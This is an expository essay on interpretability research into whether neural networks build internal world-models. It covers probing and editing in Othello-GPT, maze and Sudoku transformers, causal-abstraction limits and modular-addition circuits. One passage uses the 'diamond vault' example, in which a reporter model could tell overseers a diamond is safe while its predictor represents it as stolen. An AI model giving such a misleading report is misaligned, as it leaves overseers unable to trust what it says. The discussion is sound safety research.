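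One reply is that the behaviour is too unstable to interpret. It is hard to say that a person has a settled belief if their answer to a question changes with its phrasing, and language models' answers often do. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models offer little behaviour to interpret, but we have complete access to their internals, so it makes sense to look inside. The claim that they offer little behaviour has weakened since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks as agents.

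Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) against all three common methods of measuring a model's degrees of belief from its behaviour. A model's stated confidence depends partly on chance in how it generates text. The consistency of its answers over many attempts depends on sampling settings that the user chooses. The probability of a token differs from the probability of a claim, because a model might divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" while being equally sure of the fact in each case.

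Chalmers (2025) proposes looking inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that function like beliefs in some ways without having all the features of human belief. This would let researchers ask what a model represents as true without first deciding whether it has a mind.

The diamond vault is a useful test of interpretationism. Someone who interpreted only the reporter's answers would conclude that a human simulator believes the diamond is safe. An interpretationist can reply that the predictor's output is behaviour too. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. If the predictor correctly forecasts the rip and the empty pedestal behind it, the best interpretation of the whole system is that it represents the diamond as gone. But this interpretation is available only because the camera eventually shows the empty pedestal. If the screen never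 rips, the footage is the same whether or not the diamond is there, and only the predictor's internal states could reveal the difference.

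## Editing a representation to see whether the model uses it

Editing a network's activations can test whether it uses the information a probe finds. The result is hard to judge in an ordinary language model, because nobody can say exactly what the model should write if Paris were a little further north. Board games make this easier because the rules determine which moves are legal in every position, so an experimenter who edits the model's representation of the position knows how the output should change.

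### A network that saw only lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can flip many times in one game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games, each written as a list of moves. The moves were legal but otherwise random, so there was no strategy to learn. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the data did not describe the board or specify that C4 is next to B4.

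After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had simply memorised games, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5, one of the four legal first moves. That copy's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the result.

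They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20.4% of squares, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did much better, misclassifying only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. This suggests that the probes weren't just computing the board from traces of the moves.

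### Changing one square

Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on C4, a white disc on D4 and E4 empty. Black can play E4 because that traps the white disc. If D4 were black, E4 would be illegal unless it trapped a white disc in another line. An experimenter can change D4 to black in the network's internal board without changing the list of moves. If the network uses that board, it should then stop predicting E4.

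Li, Hopkins and colleagues made such edits by turning the training of a probe around. Training normally adjusts the probe until its reading matches the board. Here they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations x until the probe read the board they wanted:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board and α sets the size of each step. They had to repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on activations that the edit hasn't touched and would partly undo it.

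The score compares the N legal moves in the edited position with the network's top N predictions and counts the illegal moves predicted plus the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors, and an average of 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

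For another 1,000 positions that could never occur in a legal game, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the study's most impressive result because the network can't have stored the right answers for these boards or switched to a game it had memorized. Its later layers seem to compute the legal moves from whatever board the edited activations represent.

The same technique can show which squares matter to a prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

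### "Mine" and "yours"

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the board representation was essentially non-linear because linear probes had failed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network and changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% using the old labels.

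A little algebra explains why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. With 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, the disc's colour is

c = m × t.

If the network stores m and t as separate directions, a linear probe can add them in any proportion but can't multiply them. Averaged over Black's and White's turns, m alone doesn't predict the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, as the earlier probes presumably did. The scores fit this explanation. About 53% of squares in the data are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%.

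"Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players. With "black" and "white", the network would need to take account of whose turn it is. We would expect this choice from Zhang and colleagues' theorem, in which a network recovers whichever variables make its tasks simplest, although their proof doesn't cover Othello-GPT.

With the new labels, editing a square takes a single vector addition at each layer:

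x′ = x + αp,

where p is the probe's direction for, say, "D4 is mine". This reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the more elaborate method, which scored 0.12. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for "this disc has just flipped". Subtracting it reduced the error from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network represents, and to some extent uses, a property that the first experiment hadn't looked for.

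The experimenters first labelled pieces as black or white, but the network represented them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so the first probes weren't wrong about the board, but they had to be non-linear because of the labels the researchers had chosen. The early edits worked even though the researchers' categories differed from the network's. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the network uses the information, but much weaker evidence that it uses the experimenter's categories.

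The right categories for describing a representation may not always be clear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This could be called a non-linear representation of distance, but it could equally be called a linear representation of squared distance, which is what Newton's law divides by.

The network seems to use shortcuts as well as its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the full board first became readable with the layer at which the right moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer, and this happened more often as the board filled up. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in the second half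 of games, with 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. This suggests the network still uses the board then, but the edits alone would not have revealed the shortcuts.

### Seven more models and some mazes

Othello-GPT is one small network, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same kind of data, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained some versions from scratch and others that were already pretrained on ordinary text. Every model's error rate on the next move was below 0.1% after training on the full set of random games, but between 34% and 77% after training on only 2,000 games. Pretraining on text didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the models worse. Even the models trained on all the games made errors 3% to 6% of the time when they had to produce two moves in a row.

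Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' internal states by fitting a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to another's. After mapping, the average cosine similarity was between 69% and 97%, depending on the pair of models, the data and the fitting method. They consider this much stronger evidence for a shared model of the board than the earlier probes provided.

Yuan and Søgaard's comparison is good evidence that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves, but weaker evidence about how they do it. The models had seen only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on random games still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Their vectors could be similar because they all recorded which squares had been played, or how far the game had gone. The experiment also compared representations without editing them, so it doesn't test whether the models use them.

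Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) came closer to repeating the Othello edits in a new setting. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, they trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each maze was a list of connections between neighbouring cells, in random order and separated by semicolons, followed by the start, the target and the path. The mazes had no loops, so each had exactly one solution. They studied two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, that differed mainly in how they encoded token positions. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

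In both networks, parts of the first layer's attention gathered information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that followed. Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors just after that layer and looked for features that indicated particular connections. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan used two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all of them, which may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks along a single probe direction had failed. The autoencoders learned their features without labels, but the researchers used labels to identify the ones that represented connections.

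For each connection feature, Spies and colleagues ran 200 tests. In each test, they either raised the feature to a high value or set it to zero, then checked whether the network's path suited the altered maze. Adding a connection worked better than removing one. They suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Alternatively, later layers could recover a deleted connection from the original text, which still names both cells.

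Stan couldn't solve mazes with more connections than it had seen in training, because it had never learned to handle such long inputs. But when the researchers added the extra connection by editing its activations rather than the input text, it took the new route in 35% of cases. Although that rate is low, some of Stan's path-finding must work on its internal representation of the maze in a way that doesn't depend on the length of the input list.

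### Representations that sit idle

The Othello and maze networks learned their representations during training. A language model can also pick up a new structure from its prompt, but that structure can be present without being much use.

Suppose each cell of a 4×4 grid holds an unrelated word, such as "city" or "wing", and a prompt lists the words along a random walk between neighbouring cells. Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that, as the walk gets longer, a language model's vectors for the words shift to match the layout of the grid. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use this arrangement. They call a representation "deployable" in a context if it helps cause the response there, and "inert" if it can be decoded but doesn't help cause the response.

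In a study of four open models (three from Google's Gemma 3 family, plus OLMo-2-13B), the models reliably continued a walk through a grid of words with a neighbouring word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled to do this when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply, although their vectors matched the grid equally well in both cases.

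In a harder test, Lepori and colleagues gave the models a walk, then examples of a rule such as "go two cells down", and asked them to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy reached about 40% on 4×4 grids. For one-step rules, guessing a neighbour seen in the walk would score about 30%. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt included each word's coordinates, so working out the rule wasn't their only difficulty. The words' vectors also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, which may mean that the models didn't carry the map over to the part of the prompt where they needed it.

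GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering, had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the grid was described explicitly, the Gemini models made almost no errors.

These results are strong evidence that the models had trouble using the map. The evidence that the map had no effect is indirect, because Lepori and colleagues inferred this from poor answers and weaker representations and didn't remove the map to see whether the answers changed.

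Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, did remove it. They also added worked examples to the prompt, each with its own walk, rule examples and correct answers. Each worked example placed the words differently on the grid, so the model couldn't copy answers from one to the next. Accuracy improved in all nine models they tested, and it also improved when the worked examples used a different shape of grid. Lepori and colleagues had tried adding up to three worked examples without much success, but their examples kept every word in the same place.

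The worked examples moved the map to different directions in activation space, so a probe trained on activations from prompts with examples failed on activations from prompts without them. The examples didn't make the map any clearer, since probes identified which words were neighbours about equally well with 0 examples and with 32.

To test whether the model was using the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased it from the vectors of the words in the walk. If h is a word's vector, h̄ the average over all the words and Π the projection onto the directions that hold the map, the edit is

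h′ = h − Π(h − h̄).

The map edit gave every word the same position on the map and left the rest of its vector unchanged. The researchers then retrained the probe and repeated the edit, in case the network kept a second copy of the map. As a control, they made equally large edits in random directions, to separate the effect of losing the map from the effect of disturbing the network. The map edit lowered the probability of the right answer more than the random edits did, and the gap was larger when the prompt contained worked examples.

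Matsutani and colleagues say that use of the map increased but was "still partial", and that some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out candidate answers. Worked examples also helped language models choose legal Othello moves, but the researchers report no similar test of an internal board.

Whether a model uses a representation may depend on the task and the prompt. The same model can have the same representation after two different prompts but rely on it more after one than the other. An edit that has no effect is therefore evidence only about the task and prompt on which it was tested.

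### Matching any network to any algorithm

The most serious objection to evidence from edits applies to successful edits. Many editing experiments test for causal abstraction, meaning that a network behaves like a simpler algorithm both on ordinary inputs and when someone changes its intermediate steps.

One task is to decide whether two pairs of items are either both matched or both mismatched. An algorithm for this checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and answers "yes" if the two results agree. For the input (A, A) and (B, C), the results are "match" and "no match", so the answer is "no". If the left result is replaced with the one from another input, whose left pair is (D, E), both results are "no match" and the answer becomes "yes". If a network implements this algorithm, it should be possible to find the part of its activations that holds the left result,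 swap in the same part from the other run, and get the same change of answer. The usual score is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the one the algorithm gives after the same swap.

To find where a network might represent an algorithm's variables, researchers fit a map that translates the network's activations into separate slots, one for each variable. They replace the value in one slot with its value from another input, translate back and run the rest of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect match exists between practically any network and any algorithm for the network's task.

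Sutter and colleagues' theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that any possible answer can be produced by some setting of any given layer's activations. The network must also have enough neurons to mirror the order of the algorithm's steps, and it must give the right answers when no one edits its activations. They argue that these conditions are reasonable for real networks.

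The map can run the algorithm itself. Every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's results and put them in the slots. After the swap, it can compute the algorithm's new answer and produce activations that make the network give that answer. The network only has to record the input and be able to produce each answer, because the map does the computation in between.

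This also happens in practice, even when the network can't do the task. With a powerful enough map, a small untrained network matched the algorithm for comparing pairs on more than 80% of swaps. Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. Complicated maps produced a near-perfect match in Pythia models with random weights. Sutter and colleagues trained these maps to make the model's output after a swap match the algorithm's, but measured the matches on new examples, so testing on held-out data doesn't solve the problem.

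A linear map, by contrast, came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and its success roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. This is a reason to allow only simple maps, but that restriction has a similar weakness to the one Li, Viégas and Wattenberg placed on probes. Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that networks store some features non-linearly. A linear map could miss those features, while a map powerful enough to find them might also find things that aren't there. They know of no principled way to choose between the two.

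*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older worry in philosophy that, under a loose enough interpretation, almost any physical system counts as running almost any program. Philosophers had hoped to avoid this by also requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions. The theorem suggests that this requirement isn't enough without some limit on the allowed translations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is, and discusses a stricter definition that gives every variable its own block. But separate blocks alone can't solve the problem, because a cheating translator also gives each variable its own block.

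The evidence from Othello-GPT holds up fairly well here, especially in Nanda and colleagues' version. Each edit adds one fixed vector for one square, so the map can do little computing itself. Nanda and colleagues also trained their probes only to read the board, not to produce particular moves, so they hadn't fitted them to the correct change in the network's predictions. Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, trained their map only to produce the right output after a swap. The original gradient edits to Othello-GPT are a little easier to doubt because they used a more flexible probe, but that probe wasn't trained on the desired moves either.

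In 2022, linear probes using the labels "black" and "white" failed to find a board that Othello-GPT was using, so a rule that allowed only linear maps would still have led to the wrong conclusion. Restricting the map guards against false discoveries, but researchers must also find the right variables. Even with the right variables, an edit starts from a board that is already in the activations, which leaves open how Othello-GPT computes that board from a list of moves.

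## Tracing the whole computation and comparing it with the rules people wrote

A probe can find a board in a network's activations, and an edit can show that later layers use it. Neither shows how the network computes the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. To find out, researchers trace the mechanism by working out from the weights what each component reads and computes, and where it writes the result. If they succeed, they can write down the network's method and compare it with the rules people use for the same task.

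### Addition on a clock face

So far, tracing has worked best on very small tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where totals wrap around after 112 as hours wrap around after 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network learned to add by rotating points around circles, whereas a person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was more than 112.

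In clock arithmetic (modulo 12), for example, each number n can be placed on a circle at an angle of 30n degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. Adding the two angles gives 480°, which is 120° after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 4, so 9 + 7 = 4 modulo 12.

The network can't add the angles directly, because it stores each number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

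cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For 270° and 210° these give −0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 120°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and this point. The correct answer, 4, scores 1, but 3 and 5 are close behind at 0.87. Adding scores from more circles widens the margin. On a second circle, where each number is 150° further round than the last, 4 scores 1 again but 3 and 5 score −0.87. The correct answer's total is then 2, and no other answer's total is more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues traced used five circles.

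They checked this account by replacing parts of the network with their formulas. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP raised the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) by only 3% and didn't change accuracy. Keeping only the parts of the neurons' activity needed for the two identities lowered the loss by 77%. When they deleted the ten directions that hold the cosines and sines for the five circles, the network did worse than random guessing. So the network uses the circles and very little else. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggested that a causally complete model might be achievable for this kind of task.

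The trace also revealed learning that had not shown up in test scores. For roughly the first 10,000 passes through its training data, the network was perfect on the sums it had seen and poor on the others. Its test accuracy then rose sharply, a pattern that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had been forming since about pass 1,400, while the network still relied partly on memorised answers. They could measure its growth only because they had already analysed the finished network, and Barez and colleagues note that such measures typically require this.

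### The same answers by a different method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second method, which they call the Pizza to distinguish it from the first, the Clock. A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the modulo 12 example, the midpoint between 9 and 7 is inside the circle, at an angle of 240°. Doubling that angle gives 480°, or 120°, which is again the position of 4. The midpoint between 3 and 1 is at 60°, which also doubles to 120°. All the pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the pizza a midpoint is in.

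Unlike the Clock, the Pizza can't distinguish some sums on a single circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network again makes up for this with several circles, on which different pairs are opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

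The choice of method depends on the architecture. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can supply, whereas the Pizza requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. As Zhong and colleagues turned attention down, the networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza, although both methods gave perfect accuracy. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unanalysed. (Claude, Anthropic's language model, adds ordinary numbers in yet another way.)

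Equal performance and a successful probe therefore don't show what theory a network has learned. A probe for circles, for example, would succeed on both Clock and Pizza networks.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza, though they differ in detail, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, for example, only 4 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 4. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the circles together single out one.

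A trace can also leave a step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by running every possible input through the MLP, which shows that the MLP doubles the angle but not how it does so.

### How Othello-GPT fills in its board

In Othello, a new disc flips every line of opposing discs that it traps, and this short rule applies everywhere on the board. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how Othello-GPT computes the board state that earlier researchers had decoded and edited, and found many much narrower rules.

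One neuron in the second layer responds if the last move was A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the internal board towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4. This rule works only in that one place, so the same situation a row lower needs other neurons. The rule is also sometimes wrong because it ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, but later layers usually correct the resulting errors in the board.

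Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in the step from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that can make some move legal, and neurons in three layers detected about three-quarters of them almost without error. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had gone, which helps predict legal moves because some squares, such as the corners, are rarely legal early on. The team's best guess was that the network's whole method is a "bag of independent heuristics", though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

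That guess now looks about half right. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search and found that short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well in one of the layers that pick legal moves. They then switched off the neurons for one arrangement of discs that makes a given square legal. For squares away from the centre, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that arrangement, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different arrangement made the same square legal. The effect is specific, but in most positions other mechanisms kept the move's probability up. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar's (2025) work on circuits that carry changes of ownership across the whole board from one move to the next. These circuits don't fit the description of narrow rules.

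### Epicycles or an orrery

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell writes that she was unconvinced by the first Othello probes but much more impressed by the success of the linear ones, which she and some collaborators tried and failed to debunk. She accepts that the internal board has a causal effect on the network's moves. But if the network builds that board from a mass of local rules, she thinks it is less like an orrery than like Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets fairly well by piling circles on circles. She wants a world-model to be abstract and easy to use, and a rule about A4, B4 and C4 doesn't help on a 10×10 board.

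One reply to Lin and colleagues' post was that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this architecture can do. A person updates the board after each move, starting from the previous board. Othello-GPT processes all the moves in parallel, and each layer can use only the outputs of earlier layers. It finishes computing the board for each move at around layer 5, so the finished board for one move comes too late to help compute the next. It therefore has to estimate each board from unfinished versions of the earlier ones, and rules that are usually right are a sensible way to do that.

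Freeborn (2026) offers a more generous standard in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. A system understands a property of a domain if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the domain in a stable way and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn counts a regularity as real if describing it takes less space than listing the data and it predicts much better than chance. Othello-GPT's narrow rules pass easily because they give the right answer in far more games than the network could have memorised. Freeborn calls this kind of understanding "fractured" because it consists of locally reliable pieces instead of a few principles that apply everywhere.

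The disagreement shrinks if we separate the state of the game from its rules. Othello-GPT has a good model of the current position, and the success of the edits doesn't depend on how the network computed that position. The rules for updating it are in the weights, where the network seems to have a long list of special cases instead of the single rule people use. Mitchell's complaint is about these rules. Her 10×10 test would be fair, but nobody can run it on the existing network, which has no tokens for the extra squares.

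Some game-playing networks represent more than the current position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations. This is a step towards a model that can be run forward, as an orrery can.

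### Rows, columns and boxes

In Sudoku, the learned structure is much closer to the written rules, which require each row, column and 3×3 box of the 9×9 grid to contain every digit once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each puzzle was written as a list of clues followed by the steps a solving program took, such as "put a 9 in row 3, column 5". The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely.

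Linear probes at the end of the clues identified a cell's contents only about 80% of the time. Probes for whether a given row, column or box contained a given digit were perfect in the middle layers. Probes for which digits could still go in a given cell were perfect too, but that doesn't require the network to describe the board cell by cell. A digit can go in an empty cell exactly when it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so a linear probe can get the answer by adding the row, column and box signals.

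The probes' directions support this explanation. Suppose each "this digit can go here" direction is the sum of three unrelated directions of equal length, one each for the row, the column and the box. Two cells that share only a row have one of the three in common, so their cosine similarity should be 1/3. Two cells that share a row and a box have two in common, so theirs should be 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65.

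The 80% figure for cell contents is weaker evidence, because the network can look back at the clues, as the models in the container-planning task could with their prompt.

To test whether the network uses the row, column and box directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited them to mark the digit the network was about to place as already present. The network's top choice changed in 99% of cases, and after edits in the layers with the strongest effect, about three-quarters of the new choices were legal on the real board. They also traced the computation before and after these directions. Some attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) specialise in particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the scores of digits already there. When the researchers disabled a head that covers columns 4 to 6, the scores of illegal placements rose in those columns and fell slightly elsewhere.

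The last layer contains 91 neurons, one or two for each cell, that each respond when only one digit remains possible in their cell. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about the same amount, so it doesn't affect which digit is chosen. This is enough because earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first 98.77% of the time. On boards with two such cells, disabling the neuron for the cell that the network was about to fill lowered the probability of that move by 0.59 and had little effect on the other cell.

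The solving program always fills such cells first, so the network more or less had to learn to detect them to fit the training data. The organisation by rows, columns and boxes is more interesting. It probably arises because checking whether a row contains a 5 only requires combining the clues in that row, in any order, which attention does easily. In Othello, the order of the moves matters, and the network's rules are much messier. However, the Sudoku result comes from a single network, and the evidence that the network uses these directions comes from one editing method.

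### One skull, two networks

Messy internals might be the normal result of training. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that networks trained towards a fixed goal tend to develop a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled when things that should be independent affect each other. As an example of entanglement, they imagine an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background.

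Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked from a set of 15 and an evolutionary algorithm bred new ones from them. Each image is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns the pixel's colour. They trained a second network by gradient descent, the standard method, to produce the same skull. The two pictures look identical, and because each picture shows its network's output for every possible input, no test of behaviour could distinguish the networks.

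The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and the rest of the skull builds on it. The trained network produces a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network such changes distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues also described the trained network's activity along different directions, in case that revealed order, as it had with Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours". The disorder remained, as it did when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

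However, a result about a single image may not apply to language models. The second network's training did not reward reusing one half of the skull for the other, whereas the evolved network came from a long series of changing pictures. Gradient descent can also produce tidy mechanisms. In modular addition, a penalty on large weights pushed the network to replace its memorised answers with the rotation method.

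For language models, Kumar and colleagues point to GPT-3, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts but failed every time on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. This could mean that GPT-3 has separate mechanisms for adding different things, or that it has one unreliable mechanism that some words disturb. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models but argue that the fractures could remain. That is possible, but then the hypothesis can only be tested by examining the models' internals.

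### An equation in place of the activations

The best evidence of order in large models comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They started from an old puzzle. If a network represented a sentence by adding up vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. One solution is to combine each item (the filler) with its position (the role) before adding. Let A be 1 and C be 3, with (1, 0) for first place and (0, 1) for second. Then

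CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1),

while AC is (1, 3). In the general version, fillers and roles are both vectors f and r, and the representation is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, they then replaced the model's vectors for the changing part of the prompt with the equation's output. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

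McCoy and colleagues also used the equation to edit the model. Given −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move the word "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%. They conclude that the model is approximately symbolic, since a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time.

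Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a reason to doubt any close match between a network and a neat description, but the reason is weaker here because the equation is simple and McCoy and colleagues fitted it to the activations rather than to the answers they wanted. Still, they chose the roles themselves, and a separate program worked out which word had which role. The equation might also include distinctions that the model doesn't make. It is not a trace of the computation, because it describes the finished representations without explaining how the model computes them.

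So both papers could be right. A model could store "polite" and "subject of the sentence" in an orderly way and still process them through a disorganized set of duplicate mechanisms.

One experiment by McCoy and colleagues bears directly on fracture. They fitted the equation without certain combinations, such as a particular word as the subject, and tested whether it could predict the model's vectors for them. If the model stored each combination separately, the equation would have no basis for predicting the omitted ones. It predicted them much better than that would allow on every task except arithmetic. Arithmetic is also the subject of Kumar and colleagues' GPT-3 example.

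McCoy and colleagues also discuss a problem for their own view. Networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appears only as the subject often make mistakes when it is the object, which shouldn't happen if they combine words and roles freely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce orderly representations only for combinations that occur in the data. The representations would then be less orderly where examples are scarce, which is also where Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to do the most damage.

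## Judging a world-model by behaviour: the Manhattan taxi dispute

Tracing a network's internals is slow, and companies that sell access to a model often keep its activations private, but a test of behaviour needs only the outputs. If a network has learned how a domain works, its answers should be consistent with each other in the way the domain requires, whatever mechanism produces them. Vafa and colleagues built a test on this idea, applied it to networks trained on taxi directions in Manhattan, and concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map. Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of one of those networks and found an accurate map inside it.

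### Why legal moves prove little

The obvious behavioural test checks whether the network's next move is legal, but a program with no information about the board can pass it. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move unless it picks a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

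The test fails because different states often allow the same next move. Suppose a one-way street runs east to a river, with no turnoffs from intersection X onward. X is three blocks from the river, and intersection Y is two. "East" and "east, east" are legal from both. Only "east, east, east" distinguishes them, because it is legal from X but would run into the river from Y. A network that confused X with Y would therefore pass any test of its next turn.

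The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalises this to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the most compact description of such a world, any two different states can be distinguished by some sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other. The sequence may be long, so a test has to cover several moves in a row.

### Compression and distinction

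Vafa and colleagues derive two measures from the theorem. They count a network as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn in that continuation a probability above 1%.

*Compression* concerns two routes that lead to the same state, which for a taxi means the same current intersection and destination. On a square block, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead from the north-west corner to the south-east corner. The network should accept the same continuations after either route. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the network after the first route and check them after the second. The pair scores 0 if the network gives any turn in these continuations a probability below 1%, and 1 otherwise.

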